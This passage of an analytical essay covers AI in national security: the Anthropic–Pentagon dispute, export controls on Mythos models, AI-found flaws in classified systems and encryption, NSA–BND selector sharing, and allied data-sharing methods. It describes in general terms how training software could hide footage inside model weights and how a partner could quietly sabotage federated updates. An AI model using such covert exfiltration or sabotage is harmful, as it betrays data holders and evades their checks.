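NSPM-11 came out of a dispute over such limits. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. This account comes from Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

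Two federal courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a judge in Northern California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). That court, the DC Circuit, found "ample support" for it, though one judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

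The government's best argument is about reliability, since a commander can hardly plan an operation around a model that a company might turn off partway through. NSPM-11 calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict" and blames earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. Nguyen adds that the government relies on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

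But the limits in Anthropic's contract posed a different kind of risk from a sudden shutdown, because a buyer who sees a limit in writing before the sale has time to find another model for the forbidden use. The reliability argument is therefore a much stronger reason to ban off switches than to demand that vendors allow every lawful use.

NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it makes agency heads and commanders responsible for compliance and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Nguyen is more sympathetic to it, but he also thinks the executive shouldn't decide alone what is lawful, and he wants Congress to write the ban on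 unlawful domestic surveillance into law. This seems better than either side's position in the dispute, because a company can't check what happens on a classified network, while congressional committees can at least demand to see the records.

The dispute also gives agencies a practical reason to prefer retrieval over training. An agency that changes suppliers can connect a new model to the same documents and the same guard, though it has to repeat its tests. If it had trained the old model on its secret reports, it would have to train the new one from the beginning. Cutting ties with a supplier completely is also hard. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and intelligence agencies were testing their systems with an Anthropic model while the dispute went on.

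### Governments that restrict models

On June 12, a week after Trump signed the memorandum against vendors' off switches, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, according to Finley's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The models became available again on July 1.

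The government cited a potential security issue, but Anthropic said the issue didn't justify the order. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives asked the administration to withdraw it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely so, and that taking good tools away from defenders was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. If other models could do the same work, the order delayed attackers very little.

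The order was also in tension with an executive order from ten days earlier, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Lawfare's article describes the two together as a licensing system in practice. A company that may have to withdraw a model after release has a strong reason to join the voluntary tests beforehand.

DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA wants these tests to cover "all" AI models, although its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. A tester who sees only some companies' models can't tell whether a dangerous ability is unique to one of them, which was the point in dispute over Mythos. But a single agency with access to every leading model would know more about each company's unreleased work than any competitor does, and the NSA has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws.

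China has proposed a different kind of control in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, which its commerce ministry published on October 16, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Models already released as open source are exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

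The Chinese draft therefore protects the weights. A foreign customer who uses a model over the internet gets only answers, while one who installs it abroad gets a copy that could be studied or stolen. The draft would not address distillation, which needs only answers. The American order instead restricted users, including those who never held a copy, but it would not stop a thief who already had the weights from using them.

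The draft would close off the more useful arrangement for a foreign intelligence service, which is to run a restricted model on its own isolated network. The service can't send secret documents to a website in China, and that kind of deployment would require permission. It could still use an openly released Chinese model.

### Mythos inside classified systems

According to Finley, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. If Mythos had broken in from the internet, the air gap would have given almost no protection.

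An American official told Finley, on condition of anonymity, that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had used Mythos in a test of highly sensitive systems. The model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it had exploited them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody had broken in from outside. That article relies on the same official, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

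Neither account is ideal evidence, because Warner was repeating what Rudd had said, the official was anonymous, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's version is more specific and probably closer to what happened, although an official has a reason to play the problem down. In both versions, the agencies invited the model to attack, so the test doesn't show how hard it is for an outsider to cross the air gap.

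The defences behind the air gap appear to have been weak in places, and an attacker can get past the gap. In 2008 a flash drive carried malware into classified American military networks, as William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed in 2010. An intruder used to need time and skill to find the next weakness. If a model can find several within hours, the agency has less time to notice the intrusion. The agency can use the same model to find the flaws first, but it then has to patch them quickly on networks where maintenance can shut down a headquarters.

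### The breach of November 2026

In November 2026 hackers broke into a system used by the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) describes the system as a network for analysing public and commercial material. The hackers are thought to have used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier that year for cyber defenders and that anyone could download. Investigators saw some signs that China was responsible but didn't know who had carried out the breach.

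The breached system was unclassified and connected to the internet, so the breach didn't test an air gap. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the breach involved no classified networks or information. The source is anonymous, but the account matches what unnamed people told The New York Times, whose article The Straits Times reprinted.

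Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary who saw analysts' searches would get a good picture of American priorities and blind spots. The reports don't say whether the hackers saw any searches. Private search wouldn't have helped against this attack, because it hides a question from the computer that holds the data, and the hackers were inside the system where the analysts typed their questions.

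An agency could hide its analysts' queries by copying public material through a one-way link and letting analysts search it only on the classified side. An outside hacker would then learn which news services and satellite images the agency collects, but not what anyone looks up. However, this would bring back the copying and storage costs that private search was invented to avoid, and analysts couldn't follow links to pages the agency hadn't copied.

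## Sharing search terms, models and data with allies

An isolated network keeps out everyone outside it, including allies, who often have something an intelligence agency needs, such as an antenna in the right place, aircraft over the right stretch of sea or footage from a war. To benefit from these, the agency usually has to share something of its own. The United States gave Germany search terms, the three AUKUS countries share software for finding submarines, and Ukraine lets allies train models on its combat footage.

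### The selectors at Bad Aibling

In April 2004 the Americans gave up their listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, took over the antennas, which pick up satellite links from crisis regions such as Afghanistan and the Middle East. Under an agreement signed in 2002, the NSA supplied search terms, called selectors, the BND ran them, and the NSA received the matches. By 2013 the NSA had supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors, according to the blog article *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015).

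The number of targets was much smaller than the number of selectors because computers write the same email address in several ways, for instance with "%40" in place of the @ sign, and each version counts as a separate selector. Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge who investigated the affair, found about eight selectors for each internet identifier among those he examined. At that rate, 7.8 million selectors would cover just under a million identifiers.

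The BND may not collect Germans' communications in this way, so it had to check the NSA's selectors before using them. Its staff did this by hand until June 2008, when a filter called DAFIS took over. Graulich's public report to the German Bundestag, the federal parliament, describes three stages:

1. DAFIS looks for obvious German features, such as the country code +49 or an address ending in .de.
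2. It compares the selectors with a list of foreign-looking numbers and addresses that the BND knows belong to Germans or to people living in Germany.
3. It looks for targets whose surveillance would harm "German interests". BND staff had introduced this category themselves, and nobody had defined it.

Four invented selectors show what the filter could miss:

| Selector | User | Likely result before late 2013 |
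|---|---|---|
| Number starting with +49 | A company in Munich | Rejected at stage 1 |
| Kenyan mobile number | A German engineer on the BND's list | Rejected at stage 2 |
| Webmail address | A German aid worker unknown to the BND | Accepted |
| Address ending in .fr | An official in a French ministry | Accepted |

DAFIS checked new selectors every week and all selectors every quarter. It also checked the intercepted messages before they went to the NSA, because a permitted selector might pick up a foreigner's call to a German.

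By March 2015 the BND's main list of rejected selectors had 39,082 entries, about 0.5% of what the NSA had supplied. More than 22,000 of them belonged to government bodies in EU countries. BND staff had noticed the first European targets in late 2005, when they found phone numbers of the aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter. But they didn't look systematically until August 2013, after the press reported that the NSA had spied on EU offices. One employee then found about 2,000 politically sensitive email addresses. Another counted about 12,000 selectors for government addresses in roughly two-thirds of EU countries. By then, most of the European government selectors had been active for more than 100 days.

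Graulich also found 401 phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers of Germans that had been active as selectors before the BND caught them, 261 of them for more than three months. The BND usually couldn't tell whether these selectors had produced a match, because matches normally went only to the NSA and the station stored them only briefly.

Graulich concluded that the NSA had seriously broken the agreement, which allowed European targets only for a few subjects. The NSA had submitted the email addresses of entire government offices. In his view, it had used a joint project as cover for spying on Germany's partners and put Germany's relations with them at risk. The NSA didn't take up his offer to discuss its reasons.

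The NSA had attached a reason to each selector, but the two services used different database systems, and BND staff couldn't read the reasons for the internet selectors. In May 2015 the BND temporarily stopped using the NSA's internet selectors because it lacked these reasons. Graulich recommended that future agreements require a reason for every selector, and that no cooperation begin until both sides' software can display it.

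The 0.5% figure is not very reassuring, because it counts only the selectors that the BND rejected. Graulich didn't examine the other eight million or so, and opposition politicians wanted someone to do so. However, an active selector for a French ministry would have caught only the small part of the ministry's traffic that passed over the satellite links the station was monitoring. The BND was also at fault. In late 2013 it found about 2,800 selectors for friendly countries in its own database and quietly deleted them.

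### Who may see the list

A parliamentary committee asked to see the rejected selectors. The government refused and appointed Graulich to examine them instead, so two opposition parties went to court. They lost in November 2016, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *In the particular case of NSA selector lists the Government’s interest* (2016). The judges agreed that parliament's right to evidence covered the lists and that Graulich's report was no substitute for them. But the lists contained American secrets, and the United States regarded the committee as an outsider. The judges accepted the government's view that handing over the lists without American consent would seriously damage intelligence cooperation.

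The Federal Constitutional Court's order refers to steps the United States had already taken and to further consequences it had announced. In effect, the service that supplied the selectors could decide whether its partner's parliament saw them. Von Achenbach and Nešković (2016) argued in *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* that the court had diminished parliament. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, told DW that much of the BND's illegal conduct would "remain in the dark".

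Four years later, the Federal Constitutional Court was stricter with the BND itself. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that the German constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad, a point lawyers still disputed when Graulich wrote his report. If the BND runs a partner's search terms and passes on the matches automatically, it must check both the terms and the matches thoroughly. Independent oversight bodies must have access to the whole process, and a partner's demand for secrecy must not obstruct them.

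German law may soon change again. By late August 2026 the cabinet had approved a bill that would expand the BND's powers to collect data and give its use of AI and automation a legal basis, according to *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026). More automation could speed up the checks, but DAFIS shows the limits of automatic checks. Graulich had no doubt that it worked reliably, yet it let through search terms aimed at European governments because nobody had programmed it to stop them.

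### What encrypted selectors would have changed

With private search, the NSA could have sent the BND an encrypted filter without revealing any of its targets. The BND could still have protected some people by removing their communications from the data before the filter processed it. For example, a call to a number starting with +49 would never have reached the filter. But this works only for people the BND already knows it has to protect. In August 2013, BND employees found the European governments by going through the NSA's selectors. They couldn't have done this with an encrypted list, and the NSA's breach of the agreement might never have been discovered.

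A method called private set intersection would let the two services find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose the NSA's selectors are the numbers 2 and 10, and the BND's list of protected people contains 2 and 6. The NSA chooses a secret exponent of 3 and the BND chooses 5. Each service raises its own entries to its exponent, divides the results by 23 and sends the remainders to the other. Each then repeats the calculation on the numbers it received, using its own exponent. The NSA sends the BND's numbers back after this second step.

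| Entry | Owner | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NSA | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | NSA | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | BND | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | BND | 2 | 8 |

The order of the exponents makes no difference, so an entry on both lists ends up as the same number. The BND sees 16 twice and knows that the NSA's first selector is on its protected list. The 5 reveals nothing useful about the second selector. (With numbers this small the BND could work backwards, but real systems use numbers that are far too large for that.)

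Either service could cheat. The BND could add a foreign politician to its protected list to find out whether the NSA is interested in that person. The NSA could submit harmless selectors for the comparison and put different ones in its filter, unless it also had to prove that the two lists were the same. The comparison can also only enforce a rule that somebody has already written down, so it wouldn't have helped the European governments before 2013, since they weren't on the BND's list.

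The NSA had a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a list of its targets would be valuable to a spy inside the BND. But after the 2020 judgment, the BND probably could not lawfully run a filter if it could read neither the search terms nor the matches. A workable compromise might be to show the search terms and the reasons for them to a few German inspectors with security clearances, and to keep the terms encrypted at the station. That would protect the list from most of the BND's staff while still allowing the inspectors to object.

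### AUKUS and the sound of submarines

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, best known for its plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers other military technology, including AI. One Pillar II project helps crews of P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft find submarines.

The P-8A drops sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound and send it to the aircraft by radio. Some can also measure the direction a sound comes from. Suppose one buoy detects an engine to the north-east, and another buoy 10 kilometres east of it detects the same engine to the north-west. Lines drawn from the buoys in those directions cross 5 kilometres east and 5 kilometres north of the first buoy, which is where the submarine should be. With only one buoy, the crew would know the direction but not the distance.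 An aircraft that can use an ally's buoys as well as its own therefore has a better chance of fixing a submarine's position.

Even these close allies treat sonobuoy data as highly sensitive. Breaking Defense (2024) explains that the data shows what a country's equipment can detect, where its buoys are and which submarines it is following. According to Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, the shared algorithm lets the three countries process data from one another's buoys.

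The United States has 120 of the 141 aircraft that Breaking Defense counts, while Australia has 12 and the United Kingdom nine. Sharing therefore gives Australia and the United Kingdom access to far more data than they could collect themselves. The United States gains coverage where its allies fly, as well as British software. The British defence laboratory Dstl announced in December 2023 that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. *Navy Will Test AI System To Track Chinese Submarines* (Capaccio, 2023) reported that the three countries' defence ministers also announced plans that month to use such algorithms on Pacific missions with data from all three countries' devices.

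Algorithms that the three countries had developed together first flew on an Australian P-8A in July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre. The Australian Department of Defence says they let the forces locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. That speed is useful only if there are few enough false alarms. If the software screens 10,000 sounds, ten of them from a submarine, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the crew gets about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so people still have to judge the results. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Wing Commander Conroy says "AI is a helper, not a decider" and that the aircraft's operators are always in control.

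Export rules can slow this kind of sharing. American arms regulations cover software and technical data as well as weapons, and exporters normally need a licence to send any of these abroad. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange much of this material without separate licences. Australia and the United Kingdom relaxed their own rules in parallel. Some sensitive technologies remain outside the exemption. The British software was running on American aircraft months before the change, so that first step can't have depended on the exemption. The exemption probably matters more for the companies that improve and maintain the software, since they would otherwise need permission for each new exchange.

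The central problem at Bad Aibling was that the NSA used a partner's antennas for purposes it didn't explain. AUKUS avoids this problem because all three countries want to find the same submarines. But a leak from any one country could show an opponent which submarine noises to make quieter, and harm all three.

Countries outside the group also have more limited access. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that access rules determine which countries can watch events as they happen and which only hear about them later. A briefing the next morning may be useless to a neighbouring country that wants to follow a submarine.

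### Ukraine's battlefield data

On March 12, 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use Ukrainian battlefield data to train AI for drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). A government resolution made this possible, and the collection contains millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). People have annotated the frames by marking what they show, for example by drawing a box round each tank. Annotation is slow, and a model needs many such examples to recognise tanks.

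Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026) reports that the offer is open to Ukrainian companies as well as foreign partners, and covers other combat systems as well as drones. But Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* describes access for "eligible allies" who want to train semi-autonomous weapons.

Ukraine apparently plans to keep the most sensitive material to itself. According to Briefly's *Ukraine allows allies to train AI models on its battlefield data*, a platform will train partners' models "without providing sensitive data" and will offer datasets that Ukraine keeps updating. Ukraine has good reason not to share copies of its footage, which can reveal where drones fly, how well their cameras work and which tactics fail.

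Partners seem to keep the models they train. CEPA, a research organisation in Washington, quotes Fedorov as saying that partners can train "their AI models" on real data while Ukraine gets faster progress on autonomous systems. How Ukraine gets that progress would depend on the terms for each partner. A company that trains a better targeting model benefits Ukraine only if it supplies Ukraine with the model or the drones that use it.

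Foreign allies and companies had asked for the data before the launch, which is good evidence of demand. But these reports date from the announcement, so they can't show how many partners later used the platform or whether their models improved.

Footage kept on a Ukrainian platform can still leave inside a model trained on it. Suppose a partner trains a drone model with 10 million weights, and its training software secretly hides footage in the last bit of each weight, which hardly affects accuracy. Those 10 million bits make 1.25 megabytes, enough for 25 compressed frames of 50 kilobytes each. Ukraine can prevent this by running only its own training software, or by rounding the weights before it releases the model. It can't remove everything the model has learned from the footage, because the partner needs the model to learn from it.

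The partner takes a risk too, since it has to put its model on a computer that Ukraine controls. A company worried about its model being copied could insist on a trusted execution environment, but that would make it harder for Ukraine to see what the software was doing with the footage.

Controlled access also gives Ukraine bargaining power. OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, which reported the plan in January, noted that Fedorov had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that Ukraine is turning the data into strategic leverage and that other countries should take note. If Ukraine gave away a copy, it could bargain with that data only once. Under controlled access, a partner that needs this month's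 footage, with the latest Russian vehicles and camouflage, has to stay on good terms with Ukraine. But Ukraine can't take back what a partner's model has already learned from the data.

### Training together without pooling the data

Ukraine's arrangement works when one country has the data. If several allies each have recordings that they won't hand over, they can use federated learning, which means training one model across several holders of data, who exchange model updates and keep their data. A round of training works like this:

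1. A coordinator sends every partner the same model.
2. Each partner trains its copy on its own data and works out how far each weight has moved.
3. The partners send these changes, called updates, to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

For example, a single weight might start at 40. Partner A's data changes it by 2, partner B's by 5 and partner C's by −1. These updates total 6, so the average is 2 and the new weight is 42. Training a real model repeats this for millions of weights over many rounds.

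Each partner keeps its own data, but the updates it sends can reveal what the data contains. Suppose the partners are training the coastguard's smuggling model from the earlier example, which has a weight for hours, a weight for years and an offset. In the usual training method, one record changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the offset is treated as a weight whose input is always 1. A ship with six hours without a transponder and two years under the same owner therefore changes the three numbers in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. If a partner trained on only that record, the coordinator could read the hours and years directly from the update. Training on larger batches makes individual records harder to recover, but researchers have reconstructed images from the updates of neural networks.

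Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing any individual update. Each pair of partners first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one partner adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Here A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 9.

| Partner | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 and +4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | −7 and +9 | 7 |
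| C | −1 | −4 and −9 | −14 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The coordinator receives 13, 7 and −14. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the total is 6.

Real systems make the numbers wrap round, so that the size of a masked number doesn't reveal anything about the update behind it. If they wrap at 100, C sends 86 instead of −14. The total is then 106, which wraps round to 6. Each pair of partners uses public-key encryption to agree on one short secret, and both calculate all their masks from it, so they don't need to exchange a separate mask for every weight.

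If C loses its connection after the masks are set, the coordinator has only 13 + 7 = 20, which still includes the masks that A and B share with C. A and B can reveal those two masks, 4 and 9, and the coordinator subtracts them to get 7, the correct total for A and B. But if C's message was only late and −14 then arrives, the coordinator can add 13, the sum of the two revealed masks, and read C's update of −1. Practical systems therefore give each partner an extra mask of its own, which the others help to remove only if that partner's message has arrived in time.

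### What a partner can still work out

Secure aggregation protects each partner less when the group is small, and intelligence alliances often have very few members. If A, whose update was 2, learns that the total is 6, it can work out that B and C contributed 4 between them. If A and C share their updates, they can subtract 2 and −1 from the total to get B's update, 5. With only two partners, each can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

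Changes in membership reveal more. If the total is 6 with all three partners and 7 when C is absent from the next round, C probably contributed about −1. The estimate is rough because the other updates also change between rounds, but a coordinator that can choose who takes part could repeat the comparison.

The finished model can also leak information about the partners' recordings. If it recognises a submarine that A has never recorded, A learns that B or C has been close enough to record it. A could also test whether particular recordings were in the training data. The partners can limit these leaks by adding noise to their updates, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

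Masks also make sabotage harder to trace. Suppose C sends an update of −100 instead of −1. The total becomes −93, and the weight falls by 31 instead of rising by 2. The coordinator can see that something is wrong but not who caused it. A more careful saboteur would make small changes that teach the model to ignore one type of ship. The coordinator can require each partner to prove, without revealing its update, that the update lies between, say, −10 and 10. This would block the update of −100 but not the small changes. The BND would have had the same difficulty with encrypted selectors, because encryption would have made an ally's selectors harder to check.

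### From finished answers to readable weights

An agency has many choices between telling an ally what it has found and giving the ally the tool that found it.

| What the ally gets | What the agency keeps secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A finished report | The tool and the raw data | The ally can't ask anything new |
| Answers to its own questions | The tool | The ally may copy the model from its answers |
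| Encrypted search terms or a small encrypted model | The readable tool and the key | The ally can't check what it is running |
| A place in federated learning | The agency's own data | Sabotage is hard to trace |
| Training on the agency's platform | Most of the raw data | The trained model may carry some of it away |
| A model in sealed hardware | The weights, while the hardware holds | A capable state may open it |
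| Readable search terms | Its sources, if the reasons don't reveal them | The ally learns who the targets are |
| Readable weights | The training data, in part | The agency can't take them back |

The best argument for sharing more is that allies collect different data. If three navies each have four recordings of a new submarine, none of them may have enough to train a reliable model, but together they have twelve. After an earlier AUKUS trial, Hugh Jeffrey, an Australian defence official, said that adaptive AI could offer "a capability greater than what any country can do alone" (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command). Sharing can also save time. A crew with the model on board can act on a sound at once, instead of asking another country and perhaps losing the submarine before the answer arrives.

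Allies who can read a tool can also find its faults. BND employees discovered a problem that the NSA either hadn't noticed or didn't want to correct. An agency may dislike this scrutiny, but it is better off if an ally points out a mistake before the press reports it.

One argument for sharing less is that a model is more likely to be stolen when more countries hold it. As a hypothetical example, suppose each country has a 2% chance of losing its copy to a spy or hacker in a given year. The chance that at least one country loses it is about 6% with three holders and about 18% with ten. The agency that built the model has little control over the others' security. Governments also change, and a country that is a close ally when it receives the weights may be much less friendly five years later and will still have them.

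Allies can have different interests. The NSA and the BND both wanted to track terrorists in Afghanistan, but only the NSA also wanted to target the mailboxes of European ministries. More trust would not have resolved this difference, so the BND needed a clear rule about European targets and a way to check that the NSA was following it.

Finished reports are probably the right starting point for most alliances, with answers to an ally's specific questions where reports are too slow. Encrypted tools are useful when the data can't leave the ally's country, unless the ally's law requires it to read the search terms. German law now requires this, at least when the BND passes on matches automatically, so the NSA has to choose between showing its selectors to someone on the German side and doing without automatic matches. Sharing a model's readable weights makes sense with a few close allies who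 have to act within minutes, as submarine hunters do. Even then, as with models on drones, it would be wise to share a model built for a single job and to have a replacement ready.

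## AI-found weaknesses in encryption and the NSA's warning of December 2026

An encrypted model or search filter on someone else's computer stays secret only as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption. For most methods, nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Cryptographers trust these methods because many capable people have spent years attacking them without success. In 2026 AI models found attacks that those people had missed, and in December the NSA called for quickly replacing much of the encryption in use. An intelligence service would also want to hide its ability to find such attacks.

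### The attacks on HAWK and shortened AES

On July 28, Anthropic published two attacks found by its Claude Mythos Preview model. One targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method for proving who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the standards institute NIST for signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of telling whether two lattices, or grids, that look different are the same grid turned another way. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the smallest type of key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion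 steps a second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Longer keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and it would then lose many of its advantages.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

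The other target was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher and the obvious choice for encrypting a stored model. AES-128, which uses 128-bit keys, scrambles each 16-byte block of data in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin, and Mythos attacked a seven-round version. At one stage, the best earlier attack had to try 256 values and look each one up in a huge table. Mythos found a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some other savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

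The attack still cannot be carried out in practice. The attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing. An encrypted 140-gigabyte model contains fewer than nine billion blocks, or about 2³³, and the attacker didn't choose any of them. The full cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. Anthropic ended its article by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in encryption that people actually use. About four months later, the government announced that a model had found such a weakness.

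### The lattice papers of November 30

In between, Anthropic published papers about the lattice problem behind two new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that could in theory solve the problem faster than any known method. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Both are post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

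The new algorithm is faster only in theory. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that against the versions people use, it is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves much too slow to be a danger. An algorithm can be faster in theory but slower in practice because theorists compare how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a new one takes n²⁰. The new method is about eight billion times slower at a size of 100, but about a hundred trillion times faster at a size of 200.

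A newly formed review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking current encryption with the new algorithm would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations, while trying every possible 32-byte key would take only about 10⁷⁷. But the group said it was reasonable to expect improvements to the algorithm, and left open whether they would ever make the attack practical. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in the mathematics was somewhat lower, although it still counted the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available. Three more papers, released the same day, strengthened confidence in a slower alternative.

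Anthropic showed drafts of the papers to the government and independent cryptographers on November 16, then published them so that others could check them. The findings behind the December warning were handled very differently.

### The warning of December 2

On December 2 the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said in a press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

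A joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day.

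None of these statements named the weak algorithms, so outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. It told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, and suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, might serve as a stopgap. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the popular 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a 384-bit curve might do for a while. (RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its primes. Elliptic-curve methods depend on a different problem, about points on a curve.)

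After receiving a private briefing, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken.

These clues point towards elliptic curves but aren't conclusive. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. The list may therefore partly restate existing policy. Prince's advice could also be deliberately broad, to avoid revealing which method was weak.

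Cryptographers also use "broken" more loosely than most people. The best publicly known attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out.

### What the companies withheld

On December 5 the two companies confirmed part of the story in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting the software won't fix them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

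The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years. Such a move is expensive, so the plan is perhaps the best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings.

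The next day, VandeHei reported in Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It isn't clear whether all of them paused the work when the administration asked.

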